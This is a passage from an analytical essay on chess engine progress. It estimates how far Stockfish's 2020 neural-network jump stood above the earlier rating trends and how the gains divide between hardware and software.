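Stockfish was still as far ahead of the old trend in very fast games as it had been in 2020, but in the slowest games the trend had caught up, much as it had on the SSDF rating list by 2013.

A handcrafted Stockfish might still have been weaker by 2026. Nobody knows whether its developers could have kept up the old rate for six more years, and more frequent draws would have reduced their rating gains too. The slowdown after 2021 may be partly real and partly an effect of draws, and ratings alone can't separate the two.

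#### The other lists since 2020

rebel13.nl shows gains of 55 points on CEGT and 27 on CCRL for 2021 up to mid-October, on one processor. The first is close to CEGT's average and the second is below CCRL's. On four processors, CEGT's gain for 2021 was only 11, but the group had not yet tested Stockfish 14. In late December, Schüle had Stockfish 14.1 at 3619 on four processors, which would make the gain 46, though with a margin of error of 40 points after 185 games.

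CEGT's later ratings also suggest a slowdown. In February 2026, Schüle listed Stockfish 18 at 3612 on one processor, 27 points above Stockfish 14's rating in October 2021, or about 6 points a year. This rate is rough at best, because the list's time control changed between those dates and its ratings may have drifted.

CCRL's numbers since 2021 are harder to use because the group recalculated all its lists in January 2024. In December 2024, Banks's *Progress over the last 18 years* put Stockfish 17 about 950 points above Spike 1.1, the winner of CCRL's first amateur championship in 2006. Spike was by then rated 2690. Another tester replied that the gap was over 1,100 points on CEGT. These gaps come to 53 and 61 points a year, but they overstate how fast the top rating rose, because the best engine of 2006 was Rybka, which is at 2921 in rebel13.nl's table for that year.

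By November 2026, CCRL estimated Stockfish's rating at 40/15 to be about 3650, only 10 points above the roughly 3640 that Banks's figures imply for Stockfish 17. In the 2024 thread, forum member Dann Corbit had guessed that Stockfish would gain another 50 points in two years.

#### Stockfish 19

In September 2026, the Stockfish team announced that version 19 was up to 44 points stronger than version 18 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. Version 19 came seven months after version 18, which had been up to 46 points stronger than version 17 after almost seventeen months of work. At face value, the yearly gain had more than doubled, from 33 points to 74.

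Announced gains tend to be larger than those on rating lists. The Computer Chess Index shows gains of 31, 10 and 27 points from version 17 to 18 at its three time controls. Its table ends in March 2026 and does not include version 19, which CCRL was only starting to test in early September.

Even if the full 44 points appeared at every time control, the average rates since Stockfish 12 would rise only to about 45, 30 and 30 points a year. Stockfish 19 would be between half a year and 1.2 years ahead of the pace from version 12 to 18, which would make it a good release but a smaller jump than the one in 2020.

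### How much do the choices matter?

The formula is simple, but anyone who applies it has to decide when the earlier trend began, which engines to include and what curve progress should follow.

#### The starting year

The index has only four releases before NNUE, so the earlier rate depends heavily on where it starts:

| Earlier rate measured from | 8+0.08 | 60+0.6 | 144+1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
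| Stockfish 8 (2016) | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Stockfish 9 (February 2018) | 3.8 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Stockfish 10 (November 2018) | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The figures are in years. The 6.0 comes from one small gain of 29 points between versions 10 and 11, so it reflects the short baseline more than NNUE.

On CEGT's single-processor list, the 2020 jump is 1.4 years if the earlier rate is measured from 2013, and 3.1 years if it is measured from 2016. On SSDF, the jump is −0.2 years using the average rate since 1984. Measuring from 2008, after Rybka's jump, lowers the earlier rate to 26 points a year and raises the 2020 figure to 0.7 years.

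CEGT's first years show how misleading a short baseline can be. The top rating rose 6 points in 2007 and 107 in 2008. Applied literally, the formula gives Rybka 3 a jump of almost 17 years, well above the ten-year threshold. On CCRL, where the top rating had risen 43 points in 2007, the same engine's jump is 1.0 year. AI Impacts separates robust jumps from the rest because of cases like this.

#### One engine or the frontier

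Stockfish's own progress differs from the frontier's. According to the Stockfish team, version 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a gain of about 80 points a year over five years, or 73 a year over the five and a half years between their release dates. Before NNUE, the top ratings on CCRL and CEGT rose by 40 to 46 points a year. The team's figure is higher partly because it includes the NNUE jump, so it can't serve as the earlier rate. Stockfish was also catching up to Komodo, which led both lists in 2014 and 2015.

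The jump in the top rating is smaller if Leela is included. In June 2020, CEGT rated Leela at 3514, well above Stockfish 11 on one core. Stockfish 12 entered at 3544 in September, raising the top rating in this comparison by only 30 points, or about eight months of progress at the earlier rate. This assumes that the slowed graphics cards CEGT used for Leela are a fair match for one core.

The difference is smaller in the bullet ratings that *Chess.com Computer Ratings* gave in late 2020, where Stockfish was 66 points ahead of its version with handcrafted evaluation and 52 ahead of Leelenstein, an engine of Leela's type. On the SSDF list, leaving Leela out lowers the top rating by 1 point at the end of 2022 and 4 at the end of 2023.

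AlphaZero never appeared on a rating list, but its lead over Stockfish 8 allows a rough estimate of how far ahead of the trend it was. Stockfish 8 led CCRL's four-processor list in 2016, after ten years in which the top rating had risen 38.7 points a year. At that rate, an engine 52 to 100 points stronger in 2017 would have been 0.3 to 1.6 years early. Counting AlphaZero would therefore move some of the progress from 2020 to 2017.

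#### The shape of the trend

AI Impacts chose a linear trend for chess. Its usual alternative, an exponential curve, doesn't suit Elo ratings because their zero is arbitrary. With an exponential trend, CEGT's 2020 jump comes out at 1.4 years. If CEGT had set every rating 2,000 points lower, which wouldn't change any prediction, the same method would give 1.0 years. The linear calculation gives 1.7 years in both cases.

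A straight line may not be the right trend either. SSDF's top rating rose 59 points a year from 1984 to 1996, 75 from 1996 to 2008 and 26 from 2008 to 2019. In the thread started by Banks, one member argued from charts of draw rates that an engine would become unbeatable at a rating of about 4200, in which case progress must eventually slow. But Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, thought ratings plotted against time looked "pretty linear". If progress was already slowing before 2020, a line through the whole record overstates what to expect for that year and so understates the jump.

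Measuring strength by the expected ratio of points won to points lost could produce a ten-year jump, but only with a straight trend line, which is clearly the wrong curve for that ratio. Elo is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply the ratio by ten. Against CEGT's best engine of 2006, the Elo formula predicts a ratio of 31 to 1 for the best engine of 2019 and 64 to 1 for Stockfish 12. A straight line through the earlier ratios rises by only 2.3 a year, which makes 2020 a jump of 13 years. An exponential curve fits much better, because the ratio had been doubling roughly every two and a half years, and it gives 1.7 years again.

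#### The ten-year threshold

AI Impacts uses the same threshold for every technology, including some with records that go back centuries. In chess it is very demanding. To be ten years early after one year, CEGT's top engine would have had to gain eleven years' worth at once:

11 × 46 = 506 points

To reach the threshold in a direct match, a new engine must score 95% against the previous leader, which means winning at least 90% of the games and drawing at most 10%. In Kaufman's match, Stockfish 12 drew 60% of its games against Stockfish 11. Even if it had won all the others, its lead would have been only 147 points, equal to 2.2 years of gains at CEGT's earlier rate.

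The absence of a ten-year jump is therefore weak evidence that nothing unusual happened in 2020. A comparison with 2008 is more informative, since Rybka 3 produced the previous big jump that year. CEGT and CCRL have too little history before 2008 for a separate baseline, but their average rates for 2006 to 2019 can serve for both years. On CEGT, the 2020 jump was slightly larger, at 1.7 years compared with 1.3 in 2008. On CCRL, the 2008 jump was 1.2 years, and there was none in 2020. On SSDF, the 2008 jump was 4.3 years and the 2020 jump was slightly negative, but SSDF changed its computer in 2008 and not in 2020.

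## How much of the gain came from software and how much from hardware?

The neural network's 93-point gain in August 2020 came from software, because Stockfish's developers changed only the evaluation and kept the processors and thinking time the same. But the gain would probably have been smaller on older processors, which lack instructions the network needs to run fast. The developers also used far more computing power to train and test Stockfish than anyone needs to run it, and ratings don't measure that.

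### Vector instructions

A vector instruction performs the same operation on several numbers at once. MMX, an early set of such instructions for PC processors, works on 64 bits at a time. SSE2 works on 128, AVX2 on 256 and AVX-512 on 512. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, all of them suit NNUE, whose layers repeat simple 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic over long rows of numbers. A handcrafted evaluation benefits much less, because it consists mostly of separate rules for different features.

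In August 2020 a Stockfish contributor who posts as mstembera timed both evaluations on one core of a cloud server. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200813-0539* (2020) lists the speeds for four builds of the program:

| Build | Vector width | Handcrafted, positions a second | Network, positions a second | Network's relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Modern" | 128 bits | 2,185,001 | 1,352,469 | 62% |
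| AVX2 | 256 bits | 2,194,006 | 1,611,263 | 73% |
| AVX-512 | 512 bits | 2,216,789 | 1,671,734 | 75% |
| AVX-512 with VNNI | 512 bits | 2,207,232 | 1,725,987 | 78% |

The handcrafted evaluation ran at nearly the same speed in every build, while the network ran 28% faster in the last build than in the first. The network's later layers mostly multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the products, which VNNI instructions do in one step.

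Older processors also needed code written for them. Next Chess Move's *Provide vectorized NNUE code for SSE2 and MMX targets* describes a patch that supplied it. The patch raised Stockfish's speed from 38,951 to 80,586 positions a second on a 1.13 GHz Pentium III, and by 36% on a modern processor limited to SSE2.

### How CCRL adjusts thinking time

To match thinking times to CCRL's reference machine, the Intel i7-4770K, each tester runs Stockfish 10's built-in benchmark, which always searches the same 3,939,338 positions. The reference machine takes 2,054 milliseconds. In *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)* (Banks, 2020), the tester Modern Times gave the formula for the 40/15 list:

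minutes for 40 moves = 15 × (tester's benchmark time / 2,054)

Stockfish 10 and Crafty, which CCRL used for its earlier benchmark, both have handcrafted evaluations. Kirill Kryukov of CCRL said the aim was for a single-processor engine to search about as many positions on one machine as on another. The method works if an engine's speed varies between processors in the same way as the benchmark's.

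A network engine breaks that condition. Take the i7-2600K, an Intel processor from 2011 that lacks AVX2. Ferdy, in *CCRL Blitz conditions*, reported a benchmark time of 2,903 milliseconds for it, so its owner should allow 15 × 2,903/2,054 = 21.2 minutes. Suppose the network runs at 62% of the handcrafted speed on this machine and at 73% on the reference machine, which has AVX2:

| | i7-4770K (AVX2) | i7-2600K (no AVX2) |
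|---|---|---|
| Time for 40 moves | 15 minutes | 21.2 minutes |
| Positions searched, handcrafted engine | 1.73 billion | 1.73 billion |
| Positions searched, network engine | 1.27 billion | 1.07 billion |

The handcrafted engine searches the same number of positions on both machines, but the network engine searches 16% fewer on the older machine. On a processor with VNNI, the network engine would search 6% more positions than on the reference machine.

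Searching 16% fewer positions makes very little difference in slow games. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, measured how many rating points Stockfish 8 loses when it searches half as many positions. The loss was 14 points at roughly the search depth reached in games for CCRL's main list. At that rate, searching 16% fewer positions would lower the rating by 3 or 4 points. In very fast games, where chess programmers often estimate 70 points for each doubling of speed, the drop would be about 17 points.

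The effect also disappears when two network engines play each other on the same machine, because it slows both. It matters when a network engine plays engines with handcrafted evaluation, as Stockfish 12 mostly did in 2020. By September 2026, Banks reported that all current CCRL testing used AVX2 builds where they existed.

Rounding can cause larger errors than this in blitz, because many programs that run engine matches accept only whole minutes. In Simon's thread *CCRL adapted TC to current hardware*, Feh pointed out that 1.5 and 2.5 minutes might both become 2, although one is 67% longer than the other. Modern Times replied that most processor-based engines perform about the same at short and long time controls, and that the blitz list was only meant as a quick approximation.

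Using a network engine as the benchmark would reverse the bias. The owner of the i7-2600K would then allow about 25 minutes, and handcrafted engines would search 19% more positions there than on the reference machine. Two benchmarks may be the fairest solution. SPEC, the computer industry's benchmarking body, takes this approach in its 2026 processor test, where *706.stockfish_r* includes both a network workload and a handcrafted one.

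### How much of the gain remains on older processors?

When Stockfish's developers added the network, they wrote that its advantage "depends somewhat on the hardware". Based on the speed measurements, the network loses roughly 17 points in fast games if it runs at 62% of the handcrafted evaluation's speed instead of 73%. Lichess, a free chess site that analyses games on volunteers' computers, found a larger slowdown. On what it called middle-aged processors, Stockfish 12 searched 2.25 million positions with its network in the time that 4 million took with a handcrafted evaluation. At that speed, 56% of the handcrafted evaluation's, the network would lose about 27 points compared with running at 73%.

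If the 93-point gain is right for processors with AVX2, the gain without AVX2 would be about 66 to 76 points. The real difference may be slightly larger, because the 93 points are an average over the mixture of processors that Fishtest's volunteers used.

There are few direct tests. Two members of the forum thread *Stockfish with new NNUE architecture and bigger net released* (Smith, 2021) reported that someone had tested Stockfish on a Pentium III and that the network still beat the handcrafted version. One of them, Henk Drost, wrote that it won "quite easily", but neither gave a score.

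The SSDF testers ran some engines on two machines. The Q6600, a four-core processor from 2007, has only 128-bit vector instructions, while the eight-core Ryzen 1800X, from 2017, supports the wider AVX2 instructions. If networks depended heavily on wide vectors, network engines should gain much more from the newer machine than handcrafted engines do. The handcrafted ratings in the table come from SSDF (2019) and *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01*, and the network ratings come from that January 2022 list, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*.

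| Engine | Evaluation | 1800X | Q6600 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 12.3 | handcrafted | 3454 | 3441 | 13 |
| Stockfish 8 | handcrafted | 3431 | 3412 | 19 |
| Stockfish 9 | handcrafted | 3486 | 3449 | 37 |
| Booot 6.5 | handcrafted | 3432 | 3359 | 73 |
| Pedone 3.1 | network | 3433 | 3356 | 77 |
| Arasan 23.4 | network | 3524 | 3439 | 85 |
| Marvin 5.1.0 | network | 3324 | 3225 | 99 |

The average gap is 36 points for the handcrafted engines and 87 for the network engines. This difference isn't strong evidence, because each gap has a margin of error of about 40 to 70 points. Stockfish and Komodo also led the list when SSDF tested them, and the best engines draw so often that extra speed adds few points. Booot and Pedone make a better comparison because they were about equally strong, and their gaps are nearly the same. Pedone's gap was only 47 points in January 2022, before SSDF's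 members played more games.

Arasan is the only engine in these lists rated on both machines before and after it adopted a network. On the Q6600, version 23.4 was 202 points above the handcrafted version 21.2. On the 1800X, the difference was about 239 points, combining ratings from January 2022 and May 2023. These gains include other improvements besides the network, but most of the improvement appeared even on the Q6600, which was thirteen years old when Stockfish adopted NNUE.

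### New engines on old computers

An engine can also improve only because it is better suited to faster computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) divided progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Christiano wanted to know how quickly programmers can improve software. He thought public information was already enough to separate the effect of better software from that of bigger computers, but not from that of better adaptation.

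Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches between an old engine and a new one:

- The old engine runs on the hardware of its time. How little computing power does the new engine need to beat it?
- The new engine runs on modern hardware. How much computing power does the old engine need to beat it?

The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for, while the second also measures adaptation to fast machines. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine might win the first match with 1% of the old hardware, and the old engine might need 10,000 times the modern hardware in the second.

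In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could search, and played it against older engines and faster copies of itself. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, running on a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994, would have matched Garry Kasparov's rating of 2850. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Kasparov in 1997.

The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured speeds of Stockfish 8 on old processors and moved the date to 1997. PC engines of the time didn't reach that level on their own hardware until about 2006. Stockfish 8 was therefore nearly ten years ahead even on slow machines, so its advantage didn't come only from being better suited to fast ones. Hippke had noted in the earlier estimate that the advantage shrank on the slowest computers, where no program can do much.

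The follow-up also measured the loss from each halving of the search, starting from a CCRL rating of 3302. Four halvings at a time give these totals:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 97 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 403 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 899 |

A sixteenfold change in speed changed the rating by nine times as much at the bottom of this range as at the top, so faster computers would have added far more rating points in the 1980s than they do now. The rating differences between individual steps are uneven, partly because Hippke played only 100 games for some of them. Hippke also kept memory constant, although very old computers had much less.

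Hippke found that Leela lost strength faster than Stockfish 8 on slower machines, especially without a graphics card. Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a simulated 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 needed about half the computing power for the same rating. Leela's networks are far larger than NNUE, so we can infer little from this about the networks in Stockfish.

The only figure for 1980s processors is an extrapolation. In *The future of computer chess*, a TalkChess thread, Roman Zhukov quoted an estimate for the 386. Stockfish 6 had run on one at about 1,000 positions a second, and Stockfish 17.1 searches about 35% as fast as Stockfish 6 on modern machines. Stockfish 17.1 might therefore search 350 positions a second on a 386, and the estimate put its rating at that speed at over 3000 Elo. The calculation assumes that the network would slow the engine no more on a 386 than on a modern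 processor, which seems optimistic because the 386 has no vector instructions.

### Old engines on new computers

For the second half of Christiano's experiment, Hippke first played Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he couldn't estimate from the result how much more computing power it needed.

Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that the older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, with a range of 30 to 35. Over the same years, processors costing under $1,000 became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish, going from 10 million positions a second on an Intel i7-4770K to 78 million on an AMD 5950X.

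With 8 times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. The gap between the versions was estimated at 379 points on CCRL and 631 in the developers' self-play tests, which exaggerate gains. Hippke divided the 189 points by each estimate and concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress and software the rest.

But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they already measure software progress alone. The gain from hardware comes on top:

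hardware's share = 189 / (189 + 379) = 33%

With the self-play gap, hardware's share of the gain is 189/820, or 23%. If we count doublings instead, software was worth five (a factor of 32) and hardware three (a factor of 8), so hardware's share is 3/8, or 38%. A range of about 25% to 40% therefore fits Hippke's measurements better than 30% to 50%.

Even that may be too high. The AMD processor has 16 cores and the Intel one has 4, so each AMD core was only about twice as fast as an Intel core. Hippke simulated the faster processor by letting Stockfish 3 run longer, and extra time usually helps an engine more than the same computation spread over extra cores.

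There are other reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer games would give the same result. Hippke recommended at least 100 games for each setting, but 100 games leave a margin of error of up to 68 points, about as much as an engine gains from a doubling of speed. If the 32-fold estimate rests on so few games, it could easily be wrong by more than the stated range.

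If each doubling of computing power adds 70 points, NNUE's 93 points equal 1.3 doublings, or about 2.5 times as much computing power. That would be around a quarter of the five doublings between Stockfish 3 and 13. At the rate Hippke measured, typical processors took three and a half years to improve that much.

An older program, the strong 2005 engine Fruit 2.1, did even worse against modern software. In *The future of computer chess* (Czub, 2025), Ronald de Man pointed to its match against a development version of Stockfish from April 2020, before NNUE. Both ran on one core of a 2020 machine. De Man said Fruit got "crushed" even with 1,000 times as much thinking time. He estimated that a single core had become less than 10 times as fast between 2005 and 2020. If so, improvements in handcrafted software were worth over ten doublings of thinking time, and improvements in single-core hardware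 were worth little more than three.

### Why other estimates give hardware more credit

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. They collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

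Software and hardware improved together for six decades, so a calculation that includes only computing power attributes the gains from both to hardware. CCRL's testers hold processor speed constant, yet the top rating on their single-processor list rose 40 points a year from 2006 to 2019. Thompson and colleagues found an average rise of 37.6 points a year for programs whose computing power was growing by 38% a year. The two rating scales aren't strictly comparable, but hardware can't have produced 88% of recent progress if ratings rose that quickly at a constant processor speed.

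Katja Grace's 2013 report used a different method. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace used earlier studies' estimates of how much a doubling of hardware improved play, and attributed the remaining progress to software. Any error in those estimates therefore causes an error in the software figure. From this kind of evidence, AI Impacts attributes about half of chess progress to hardware, but calls the estimates very noisy.

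Hardware shares of half for the earlier decades and a quarter to two-fifths since 2013 would be consistent with each other, because extra speed adds fewer points to a strong engine than to a weak one. Individual cores have also improved more slowly in the later period. In August 2020 Larry Kaufman, one of Banks's readers, was surprised at how well a 2013 processor scored in the benchmark figures, and wrote that he had overestimated hardware progress since then.

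### Computing power used before the game

All these comparisons count only the computing power that an engine uses while it plays. One commenter objected to Christiano that this leaves out training, which matters most for neural networks. The commenter argued that the search methods were old and that engines had improved mainly because newer hardware made it practical to train networks. Christiano had planned to use a version of Stockfish from before NNUE for a similar reason.

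DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours to generate AlphaZero's training games, and 4 TPUs to play its matches. The training games took 45,000 chip-hours, so the four-TPU match machine would have needed about 15 months to generate them. Leela's volunteers later generated training games on their own graphics cards.

The first NNUE networks took only days to train, so the jump of August 2020 owed little to heavy computation in training. Later versions relied on much more, because they learned from Leela's evaluations, which covered over 100 billion positions by the time of Stockfish 18. A graphics card that runs Leela's network 20,000 times a second would need 58 days to evaluate them all once. If each score came from a search of 600 positions, as in one of Leela's recent training sets, the same card would need about 95 years. Stockfish benefits from that computation even on a laptop without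 a graphics card.

Testing also takes a lot of computation. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (2025) records a small change to Stockfish's search by Stefan Geschwentner. Fishtest's volunteers played 141,120 short games and 66,576 long ones before the developers accepted it. The new version scored 50.17% in the short games and 50.28% in the long ones, a gain of 1 to 2 rating points.

A 60-move game takes up to 32 seconds at Fishtest's usual time control of 10+0.1, and up to 192 seconds at its other usual control, 60+0.6. If the games were played this way, the whole test would have needed about 200 days on a single core. Fishtest had played 485 million games by June 2017. At half a minute each, they would have taken about 460 years on one core, and many lasted longer than that half minute. Stockfish's team called the reliable supply of testing resources "key for the progress of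 the engine" when it announced version 17.1.

Programmers disagree about whether to count this as hardware progress. In the discussion of Fruit's defeat, Christopher Whittington argued that hardware had enabled most of the improvement, since larger memories and much higher speeds made new methods possible. De Man agreed that hardware had helped, citing the internet and the ability to test changes in many fast games. But he regarded the result as software progress, because anyone can run a pre-NNUE Stockfish on an old machine and see it win.

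John Kominek took a middle position in November 2025, in *The future of computer chess* (Blass, 2025). He wrote that most people run Stockfish on desktops, laptops and phones, but its team develops it on what is "effectively a supercomputer cluster". He argued that today's Stockfish wouldn't exist if the developers had been limited to the computing power of iPhones. Kominek thought it impossible to separate the credit completely, since better hardware leads to better software. The match results are compatible with his point because they measure what a program can do on a given computer, not how much computing power went into developing it.
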